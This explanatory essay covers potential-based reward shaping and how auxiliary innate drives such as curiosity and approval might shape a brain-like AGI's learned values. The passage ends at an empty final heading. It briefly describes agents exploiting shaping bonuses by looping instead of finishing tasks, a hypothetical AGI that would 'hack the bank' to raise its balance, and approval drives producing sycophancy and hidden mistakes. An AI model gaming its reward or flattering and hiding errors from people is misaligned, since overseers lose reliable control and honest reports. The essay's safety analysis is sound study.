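# Potential-based reward shaping and the auxiliary innate drives of brain-like AGI

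## What are innate drives in a brain-like AGI, and which of them are auxiliary?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward for finishing a task often comes too rarely to learn from, so designers may use reward shaping, which adds extra reward along the way for things like making progress or exploring. The agent may then pursue the extra reward and neglect the task. According to a theorem from 1999, one way of computing the extra reward, called potential-based shaping, does not change which course of action is best.

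Animals seem to depend on something similar. A kitten pounces on string long before it has to catch a meal, apparently because its brain makes pouncing rewarding. If engineers one day build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns the way a brain does, they will probably want to give it similar rewards to help it learn. They will also want those rewards to have no lasting effect on what the machine cares about. The 1999 theorem concerns agents far simpler than a brain, and a result about the best course of action may not tell us what an agent wants, so the theorem may not ensure this even though it looks like the natural tool.

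### Reward, value and prediction error

The standard textbook of the field is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and a toy example can introduce its vocabulary. Suppose a small robot moves along a corridor of four cells, with a charging dock at the far end. The *state* is the cell the robot is in. Its *actions* are stepping left and stepping right, and its *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in each state. After every step, the robot receives a number called the *reward*, which is 10 if it rolls into the dock and 0 otherwise.

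Rewards count for less the later they arrive, and each step of delay multiplies their weight by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that we set to 0.9. The *return* is the discounted sum of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) gives a compact definition of the *value function* V(s), the return the agent can expect from state s. For a robot that always heads right, the cell beside the dock has value 10, and the three cells before it, counting back from the dock, have values 9, 8.1 and 7.29.

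The robot has to learn these numbers. It starts with a guess of zero everywhere and corrects the guess after each step by the *temporal-difference (TD) error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state s′, minus the agent's previous estimate of the old state's value. Suppose each correction closes half the gap. When the robot first reaches the dock, the error is 10 and the value of the last cell rises from 0 to 5. On the next run, the step into that last cell brings no reward, but it produces an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the value of the cell before it rises to 2.25. Over repeated runs, value spreads backwards from the dock until the estimates agree with each other and the errors vanish. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word "bootstrapping" for correcting one estimate with another.

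Many agents have two parts: a *critic* that learns the value function, and an *actor* that chooses actions and uses the critic's TD error to improve. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this arrangement as the basis of many current algorithms. If the agent also learns a model of its world, so that it can predict where an action would lead before taking it, this is model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning.

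A robot that starts out with random steps will soon find the dock in a corridor of four cells, but it may never find it in an office block with one dock in the basement. As long as no reward arrives, every TD error is zero and the robot learns nothing. The designer might then add a crude curiosity drive, which gives the robot a small reward for entering a room it has not seen before.

### The learning part and the steering part

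Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that the human brain runs a complicated algorithm related to this one. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts based on which regions learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem consists of the regions that do, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. Its outputs are noise early in life, but over the years it learns a model of the world and a value function. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Evolution has hardwired most of it, and one of its functions is to issue reward.

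On this view, a squirrel and a human can have broadly similar learning machinery and still turn out very differently, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human's rewards things like social standing. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.) He calls the components of the reward function *innate drives*; some of the literature calls them primary rewards. An innate drive differs from a goal. For example, nobody is born with a drive to get out of debt; that goal develops from innate drives and a great deal of learned content about money.

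The hardwired steering part has no access to that learned content, which limits what an innate drive can be. A mouse genome can connect a detector for a dark shape expanding overhead to running away, but it can't connect the visual cortex's concept of a hawk to the same reaction, because no one can know in advance which neurons will hold that concept. An essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk explains that he links the two parts with hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors. These predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, use the animal's current thought to predict how the steering part will react.

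In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that an actor-critic agent evaluates complicated plans with its learned value function, not its reward function. The reward function has its effect afterwards, when it corrects the value function. TD learning pulls the value function towards the reward function, but the two can differ in situations unlike any the agent has experienced. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses a highly addictive drug because their value function rates taking it as bad, even though the drug would trigger plenty of reward. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone or disulfiram, medicines that spoil the reward of opioids or alcohol, which comes close to editing one's own reward function to suit one's values.

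So the desires of such an agent are in its value function, and the reward function only influences them, though very strongly. This complicates the plan of a designer who hopes to add a drive and later delete it, because deleting the line of code stops the reward but doesn't undo what the agent has already learned from it.

### How firm the picture is

In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes grants that it is controversial even to call the brain a reinforcement learner, and he attributes much of the disagreement to how broadly people define the term. He also summarises the complaints of a neuroscientist friend, Eli Sennesh. The word "reward" suggests something in the environment, although the brain has to compute it from internal signals, and the textbook framework suggests that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future reward. The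 complaint about discounting matters for shaping because the potential-based formula includes the discount factor, γ. If brains do not discount exponentially, it is unclear what a designer should use in place of γ.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists opponents of the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. They include most evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and people who think of evolution as having pretrained the cortex. Randall O'Reilly and others in the connectionist tradition of computational neuroscience are closer to Byrnes's view. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". It also reports some support, including a 2023 paper in *Nature* which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and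 brainstem. One would expect this if those regions hold many special-purpose circuits, but it doesn't test how reward turns into desire, the part of the theory that matters most for auxiliary drives.

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes defines it as an AGI that does impressive things by methods similar to the brain's, and he thinks those methods are a yet-to-be-invented variation on model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning. He guesses that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could be sooner or later. Developers train large language models differently, and according to the Asterisk essay, many AI researchers see no need for the brain's design. If they are right, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. The claims about drives below assume that he is at least roughly right about the architecture.

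### Which drives are auxiliary

A brain-like AGI would have a slot in its source code for the reward function, and its programmers could put anything there. Byrnes argues in his 2025 post that hardly anyone studies what to put. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning gives the question a few paragraphs and devotes the rest to maximising whatever reward function is chosen, and he finds the same imbalance in neuroscience. Small edits to the reward function can have large effects. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs were swapped, the same program would train itself to be very good at losing. Byrnes therefore calls for a field of "reward function design", and in the comments he names curiosity drive and reward shaping among the ideas that belong in it.

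His own inventory of what might go into a Steering Subsystem has three categories:

- **Category A** holds whatever general intelligence requires. Curiosity is his main candidate, and a drive to attend to people, language or technology is another.
- **Category B** is everything else in the human set: the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness, and also hunger, pain, awe and the fear of spiders.
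- **Category C** is anything else a programmer might dream up, such as a drive to raise a bank balance, to invent a better solar cell, or to do what a supervisor wants (which no one knows how to write).

Byrnes expects categories A and C in future AGIs by default. Category B will appear only if someone figures out how those drives work and persuades developers to include them.

This inventory sorts drives by where they come from and whether intelligence needs them. Whether a drive is *auxiliary* depends on the designer's purpose. An auxiliary drive is there to help the agent learn, and the designer does not want the agent to pursue its object for its own sake. Category A drives are auxiliary almost by definition. The bank-balance drive is not auxiliary, because the programmer wants the balance itself to go up. (Byrnes thinks it would work for a while and then fail catastrophically, once the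 AI was competent enough to borrow the money or hack the bank.) Category B drives may or may not be auxiliary. A designer might install something like compassion because she wants a compassionate machine, and something like pain only so that a robot quickly learns not to wreck its arm.

Designers usually also intend an auxiliary drive to be *scaffolding*, a signal that helps learning but leaves no lasting aim behind. The Asterisk essay describes evolution the same way. Rewards for survival and reproduction alone would come much too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution added intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration. By that standard nearly every human drive is auxiliary, including hunger, yet people want good dinners and good company for their own sake. This is a reason to doubt that auxiliary drives leave no lasting aims by default. It is weaker evidence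 about what a designer could achieve on purpose, since there was no particular selection pressure for the intermediate rewards to be removable.

### Curiosity and approval

Curiosity is the clearest case of a drive that a designer might want only for a time. Byrnes thinks of it as a bootstrapping problem. An AGI that already knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for surprises because it has learned from experience that this helps it invent things. A newborn AGI has no such experience, so it needs a reward function that makes it curious, and its programmers could probably turn that drive off later. He doubts that curiosity alone would be enough. An agent with no other drive might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in a simple mathematical automaton that it runs in its head, so he adds the drive to attend to human affairs.

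Approval is a harder case. *Social drives 2* describes "Approval Reward", an innate human drive that makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire seem to feel good about what we are doing, and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad about it. Imagining their reaction produces a weaker version of the same reward. Byrnes traces much of human life to this drive, including helpfulness, status-seeking and norm-following, but also sycophancy and hiding mistakes. He leaves open whether an AGI should have it. A developer might want it permanently, as a source of decent behaviour, or only as a teaching signal, much as praise helps a child learn manners. In the second case, a machine that kept seeking praise would be a failure.

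The corridor robot's reward for docking depends only on what happens in the world. A curiosity reward depends on what the agent already knows, so the same room can be rewarding today and dull tomorrow, and a thought alone can trigger the human approval drive. This difference will matter for the theorem because potential-based shaping starts from a number attached to each state.

### Two questions about an added reward

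A *terminal desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, while an *instrumental desire* is a desire for something because of what it leads to. Someone who reads the tax code to file a return wants to read it instrumentally and will stop if an accountant takes over, whereas an enthusiast will keep reading. The corridor robot's third cell is a numerical example of the instrumental case. Its value is 9 even though the robot never gets a reward there, and that value would fall to zero with further learning if the dock disappeared.

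Nate Soares draws the same line in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates the curiosity that people enjoy and value for its own sake, the drive that evolution used to produce certain behaviour, and the useful behaviour itself. He argues that an effective AI will need the behaviour but won't necessarily value curiosity. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the standard term "value of information" for the useful part. An agent can estimate how much a fact would help and then find it out, without delighting in discovery. One commenter on Soares's post agreed that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked how an AI would become superintelligent without the drive. Byrnes has the same worry, which is why a brain-like AGI may need the drive at the start even if nobody wants it to value curiosity in the end.

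A designer who adds such a drive therefore needs to find out whether the added reward changes the best policy, and whether it changes what the agent comes to want. The 1999 theorem is only about the best policy, and the designer can't assume that this will stay the same. Forbes and Roberts, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)*, warn that curiosity-like bonuses can often unintentionally change which policies are optimal.

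Even if the bonus for unseen rooms leaves the best policy unchanged, it can still lead a robot to like new rooms for their own sake. Suppose two brain-like robots in the office block were trained with the bonus and both now take the shortest route to the dock, but only one has come to like new rooms. As long as every room in the building is familiar, nobody can tell which one it is by watching them drive to the basement. When the owners open a new wing on the far side from the dock, that robot goes to look at it even though its battery is running down.

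## Why does potential-based shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their description quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

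The learning algorithm was working properly. On one half of each circle the bicycle gets closer to the goal and earns reward, and on the other half it gets further away and loses nothing, so every lap increases its total reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that the same is true of any bonus that rewards progress and ignores retreat. Unless every point on a loop is equally far from the goal, each trip around it earns a positive bonus, and the agent can repeat the trip. In their grid world, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, the same order of magnitude as the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents they trained with this kind of bonus learned the task.

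Giving each bonus only once stops the bonuses from piling up, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers. Suppose the corridor robot is in the cell next to its dock, where it can get 10 by docking on the next step, and the designer has put a one-time bonus of 2 in a side room. If the robot visits the side room, comes back and then docks, its return is 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1, which is more than 10, so the detour is now the best policy.

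### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. They modeled the task as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. Besides the states, actions, rewards and discount factor γ from the corridor robot example, it includes the *transition dynamics*, the probabilities of landing in each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state.

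The designer picks a *potential* Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. Usually the number is a guess at how promising the state is, such as minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

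The proof is short. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added rewards contribute this discounted sum to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The same thing happens between the second bracket and the third, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps only the two ends are left:

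γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the first term normally does too, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Since the sum is −Φ(s₀) on every path, its average is also −Φ(s₀) when the environment is random. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

The constant shift also preserves the ranking of all the other policies. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes from 2025, a policy that is nearly optimal with the added reward is also nearly optimal without it. This is useful because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum. The notes also credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

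According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the ordering of policies is the same whether or not the potential is correct. If a designer mistakenly gives the highest potential to a broom cupboard, the robot may go there often while it is learning, but the best policy still leads to the dock.

The agent also does not need to see the whole state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents saw only a small patch of the grid around them, while the program that gave the shaping reward used the full map. The sum telescopes on every path, however the agent chose it, so the argument also covers agents with a limited view. That would include a brain-like AGI, which could never observe the complete state of the world.

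*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the word "potential" comes from physics. The energy it takes to move an object through a gravitational field depends only on where the object starts and ends. A hiker who walks in a circle, for example, ends at the starting height, however many hills there were on the way. Apart from the discount factor, the total shaping reward also depends only on the starting and ending states.

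### A worked example

A shortened version of the robot's corridor shows the arithmetic. It has two cells, A and B, and a dock, G. From A the robot can step to B or stay where it is. From B it can step back to A or go on to G, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9. Without any bonus, going straight to the dock from A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and any path that never reaches the dock is worth 0.

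Now suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and pays a plain bonus of 4.5 every time the robot arrives at B. Going straight to the dock is now worth 4.5 + 9 = 13.5. But the robot can also shuttle between A and B forever and collect the bonus on every second step:

4.5 + 0.81 × 4.5 + 0.81² × 4.5 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 23.7

The best policy is never to dock. This is the bicycle's circle in its smallest form.

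The designer can instead use potential-based shaping, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(G) = 0. The step from A to B then brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which encourages the robot as much as before. But leaving B, whether back to A or on to G, brings 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. This loss comes one step after the gain, so it is discounted by 0.9, and a full loop from A is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Shuttling forever is therefore also worth 0, while going to the dock is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, the same as without any bonus.

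The shaping reward gives the robot 4.5 on entering B and takes away 5 on leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 5 on the next step is equivalent to losing 4.5 now, so the gain and loss cancel. The plain bonus has no matching loss, so the robot can profit from collecting it again and again.

The potential does change the value of being at B. Going straight to the dock from B is worth 10 without shaping and 5 with it, because shaping later subtracts the bonus the robot got for reaching B. The value of shuttling forever from B also drops by 5, from 0 to −5, so docking is still better by 10. An agent that learns from the shaped reward will learn these lower values.

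### Loops can still bring shaping reward

Single steps around a loop can bring a positive shaping reward, as the step from A to B does, but the theorem shows that no policy can gain an advantage over others by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this distinction to correct the explanation, sometimes given for the theorem, that a loop yields no shaping reward.

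Even the total for a loop need not be zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the discounted shaping sum for a loop of L steps that starts and ends at state s₀ as (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). In the example, this is zero for a loop from A only because Φ(A) is zero. For the same loop started at B, the sum is (0.81 − 1) × 5 = −0.95.

With a negative potential the sum is positive. Suppose the designer lowers the potential of both cells by 5, so that Φ(A) = −5 and Φ(B) = 0, and leaves the dock at 0. The step from A to B now brings 5 and the step back brings −4.5, so the loop nets 5 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 0.95. The robot also gets 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 for every step it stays at A.

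The best policy is still to dock, even though this looks like the bicycle problem. Every policy that starts at A gets a discounted total of exactly 5 in shaping reward, because −Φ(A) = 5. A robot that stays put gets 0.5 per step, which adds up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 after discounting. A robot that heads for the dock gets all 5 on its first step. The table shows what each plan is worth from A.

| Added reward | Go to the dock | Shuttle forever | Stay at A |
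|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain bonus of 4.5 at B | 13.5 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Potential with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential with Φ(A) = −5, Φ(B) = 0 | 14 | 5 | 5 |

Negative potentials are common because minus the distance to the goal is a natural choice. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds, an agent with this kind of potential gets a small positive reward for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall, and the reward grows with its distance from the goal. Without discounting, these small rewards can add up to more than 3 in an episode that times out after 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. A designer who looked only at the undiscounted total could easily conclude that failure earned more reward than success.

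### Is the potential-based form the only safe one?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. They write in their abstract that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. (The exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.) Specifically, an added reward that is not potential-based will make a wrong policy optimal for some combination of transition dynamics and task reward. Such a reward may still be safe in a particular environment, though Bahrpeyma notes that some readers take the converse to mean that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based.

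In the two-cell corridor, a bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose the plain bonus for arriving at B is 2 instead of 4.5. A robot at B can dock at once for 10. If it instead goes back to A, returns to B for the bonus and then docks, it gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.9, so docking at once is still better.

Now suppose the corridor is extended by one cell, so that B is two steps from the dock. Going straight to the dock from B is now worth 9, while going back for one more bonus first is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 9 = 9.09. The bonus that was safe in the shorter corridor therefore makes the robot shuttle back and forth in the longer one. A potential-based reward would not have altered the best policy after this or any other change to the corridor, provided that the potential still met the conditions of the theorem.

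A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a simple example for tasks that never end. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, they can add any reward whose expected value is the same across all states and actions. This leaves the best policy unchanged because the agent can't earn more of the added reward by acting differently.

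The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so the agent might be able to jump from any state to any other. Real designers usually know more. For example, they may know that the robot lives on a grid and can't teleport, and be unsure only about where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that in many such cases, potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only added reward that is always safe. Their main condition is that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them, so for all the designer knows, the agent may be able to choose between them.

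The converse matters more to the designer of an auxiliary drive than to someone programming a robot for one building, because nobody can list in advance the environments an AGI will operate in or what it will be able to do there. A bonus whose safety depends on the size of the corridor is therefore risky.

### What the potential and the discount factor have to satisfy

After n steps, the shaping sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on the state the agent has reached, so the theorem holds only if this term disappears or is the same for every policy, a condition the proof left out.

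In a task that goes on forever, it disappears as long as the potential is *bounded*, meaning that its values stay between some fixed limits. Any potential on a finite set of states is bounded, so the condition matters only when there are infinitely many states. Imagine an endless corridor with cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which the potential is 1 in cell 0 and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 from each cell to the next. A robot that walks outward forever gets a shaping reward of exactly zero on each step. If it stays in cell 0 it gets −0.1 on each step, which adds up to −1. Walking away is therefore better by 1, although there is nothing at the end of the corridor. The walking robot is paying off each loan with a bigger one, and the debt never comes due. (Boundedness is more than the proof strictly needs. A potential that rose by one unit per cell would be unbounded too, but the discounting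 would still outrun it.)

Most tasks end, so n stops growing before γⁿ gets close to zero. Grześ shows with a small example how this can go wrong. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a terminal state g₁ with a reward of 0, and another leads to a terminal state g₂ with a reward of 100. The agent should choose g₂. But suppose the designer gives g₁ a potential of 1,000 and g₂ a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, entering g₁ brings a total of 0 + 900 = 900, while entering g₂ brings 100 + 9 = 109, so the agent chooses g₁.

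The problem is that an agent never leaves a terminal state, so it keeps the shaping reward it gained on the way in. Grześ solves this by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. The agent then loses its accumulated shaping reward on the last step, as the robot did when it lost 5 on entering the dock. Grześ's earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward for the final step, doesn't work because differences in potential between the states just before the end can distort the choice in the same way.

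According to Grześ, Ng and colleagues placed their requirement for goal states on the shaping reward and overlooked the potential. A goal's potential is easy to get wrong because it seems natural to make it the highest. A designer can still do this by giving all other states negative potentials, so that the goal's potential of zero is the highest value.

A programmer may also cut an episode short after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. Grześ treats that state as terminal for that episode, so its potential must be zero there even if it isn't zero in other episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not apply this rule at their time limit of 324 steps, so the guarantee held only approximately in episodes that reached the limit. With their discount factor of 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

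The shaping formula must use the same γ that the agent uses to discount its rewards. If a designer leaves γ out and rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the best policy can change. Suppose Φ(B) = 30 and the other potentials are zero. The robot would get 30 for stepping from A to B and lose 30 for stepping back. Because the loss comes a step later, it is discounted, so each loop would net 30 − 0.9 × 30 = 3. Repeating the loop forever would be worth 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8, more than the 30 + 0.9 × (10 − 30) = 12 for going to the dock. With Φ(B) = 5, the same mistake would do no harm in this corridor, but it might in another environment. Matching the two values of γ is easy when a programmer sets both, and harder when nobody knows how the agent discounts, as may be the case for a brain.

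The 1999 theorem also assumes that Φ stays fixed throughout training. Later work allows Φ to change over time under certain rules, but a curiosity bonus that fades as the agent learns may not follow those rules.

### The best policy may not be the one the agent learns

The argument so far covers which policies are optimal, but not whether an agent finds one or how long that takes. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

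Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured effects of this kind in 160 training runs on small grid mazes. In one maze, a line of lava with a single gap separated the agent from the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both met the zero rule for terminal states, so neither made a wrong policy optimal, apart from the small error at the time limit. Agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with no shaping, but the straight-line potential gave no improvement, presumably because the straight line often points into the lava.

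The straight-line potential also caused more than twice as many deaths in lava early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted such an increase from the terminal-state rule. Both potentials were zero at terminal states and negative everywhere else, so stepping into any terminal state, including lava, earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards added up to the same amount whether the agent burned or reached the goal, so a fully trained agent had no reason to prefer the lava, but an agent still acting almost at random saw a bigger reward for stepping into lava than for moving towards the goal.

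In a different maze, which had a wall instead of lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential and a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned the task. The small rewards for standing still don't seem to be the cause, because the problem persisted when the potential was raised to penalize standing still. These agents circled much as the bicycle had, even though circling was never the best policy under their reward.

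## What does shaping leave behind in the agent's learned values?

In the two-cell corridor, shaping didn't change the best policy, but it lowered the value of being at B from 10 to 5. An agent trained on the shaped reward will learn that lower value, and if Byrnes is right, a brain-like AGI's desires are in its value function.

### The learned values shift by the potential

From any state s, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), whichever policy the agent follows. The value of s is the return the agent can expect from there, so shaping lowers it by exactly Φ(s):

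V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The prime marks a quantity in the shaped task. The same holds for the *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Klassen gives another derivation, starting from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with V − Φ in place of V.

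The potential depends on the state, not the action, so it lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount. The table shows this for the corridor with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5, assuming the robot acts optimally after taking the action.

| | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for stepping from A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| Reward for stepping from B back to A | 0 | −5 |
| Reward for docking from B | 10 | 5 |
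| Value of being at A | 9 | 9 |
| Value of being at B | 10 | 5 |
| Q-value at A: go to B | 9 | 9 |
| Q-value at A: stay | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Q-value at B: dock | 10 | 5 |
| Q-value at B: go back to A | 8.1 | 3.1 |

At B, docking beats going back by 1.9 in both columns.

### Why shaping stops teaching the agent anything

Suppose an agent has fully learned the shaped values. Its TD error in the shaped task is then

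δ′ = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

Every Φ cancels, which leaves r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the error an unshaped agent with the unshaped values would have on the same step. The robot still gets its 4.5 for stepping from A to B, but it now expects that reward, so the error is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 9 = 0.

If the world changes later, the two robots also get the same correction. Suppose the dock starts to give a reward of 6 instead of 10. The unshaped robot expected 10 and gets 6, so its error is −4. The shaped robot expected 5 and gets 6 − 5 = 1, so its error is also −4.

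Neuroscientists have used this cancellation in a model of the brain. Many of them think that dopamine cells signal something like a TD error, but these cells also respond to new sights and sounds that predict no reward. Kakade and Dayan (2002) suggested in *Dopamine* that the response might reflect a bonus for novelty, and they simulated two versions of it. In one, they added the bonus directly to the reward at the first moment of a new stimulus. Learning had no effect on the resulting error because no earlier cue predicted the stimulus. The error shrank only because the bonus faded as the stimulus became familiar.

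In the other version, Kakade and Dayan gave the new stimulus a potential of 1 for two time steps. The error was positive when the stimulus appeared and negative when the potential ended. Both errors went to zero over 25 trials, although the potential was the same in every trial. The stimulus led to no reward, so its true value was 0, and the learned part of its value settled at −1, cancelling the potential exactly. When they switched learning off, the errors stayed.

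Khabibullaev and Dandekar give four conditions for the two TD errors to match exactly. The potential must be zero at terminal states, the agent must handle time limits correctly, the program must not rescale the rewards during training, and the critic must be able to represent V − Φ. Their program did rescale the rewards, so the match was only approximate. Because their potential came from the full map, it gave the critic information it would otherwise have lacked, but the critic also had to learn to subtract a quantity it couldn't observe. They suggest this as one possible reason some of their agents got stuck in loops, but they did not test it.

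A brain-like AGI could easily be in the same position. If the hardwired code computes a potential from something the learned model can't detect, the agent can't learn the offset properly, and the shaping rewards will keep causing prediction errors.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's starting Q-values. He compared two agents that use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with a Q-value for every action in every state. One agent gets shaping rewards, while the other gets none but has Φ(s) added to all its starting Q-values. Wiewiora proved by induction that if both agents go through the same experiences, each experience changes their tables by the same amount.

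For example, suppose both robots head straight for the dock on two runs through the corridor, and each update completely replaces the old estimate (a learning rate of 1). The shaped robot starts with Q-values of zero. Its first step brings a shaping reward of 4.5, which is also its error. The other robot gets no reward for that step, but it arrives in a cell that it already values at 5, so its error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. On docking, the shaped robot gets 10 − 5 = 5 where its estimate was 0, and the other gets 10 where its estimate was 5, so both errors are 5. After the second run, the shaped robot has Q-values of 9 for going to B and 5 for docking, while the other has 9 and 10.

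The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), as Bahrpeyma points out. The robots still behave alike as long as their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Wiewiora calls such rules "advantage-based", and they include the most common ones, such as always picking the best action, or doing so most of the time and picking a random one otherwise.

Shaping can change an agent's behaviour if its decision rule depends on the absolute level of its values. Suppose a robot settles for any action worth at least 8. At B, docking and going back both meet that standard without shaping. With shaping, the best action there is worth only 5, so the robot might wait for something better. People often seem to choose by this kind of "good enough" standard. If a brain-like AGI did too, an offset in its values could change its behaviour even after it had learned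 everything perfectly.

Wiewiora's proof covers agents that store their values in a table, and he extends it to several related algorithms. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the values of others. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that shaping with a potential that changes over time is not equivalent to choosing starting values.

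The equivalence also helps explain why the same potential can speed up one agent and not another. Ng and colleagues suggested using the true optimal values as the potential, if the designer can approximate them. The best action in every state then has a shaped Q-value of zero and every other action has a negative value, so there is very little left to learn. When Müller and Kudenko tried this on a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose Q-values all started at 1, or all at −1, had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

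If an agent's starting values are too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. If they are too low, it sticks with the first mediocre action because that action beats its estimate. Agents whose values started at zero learned fast but took a long time to become reliable, and moving the starting values a hundredth away from zero fixed that. For cases where the starting values are hard to set, Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential in every non-terminal state.

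### What does the shaped agent want?

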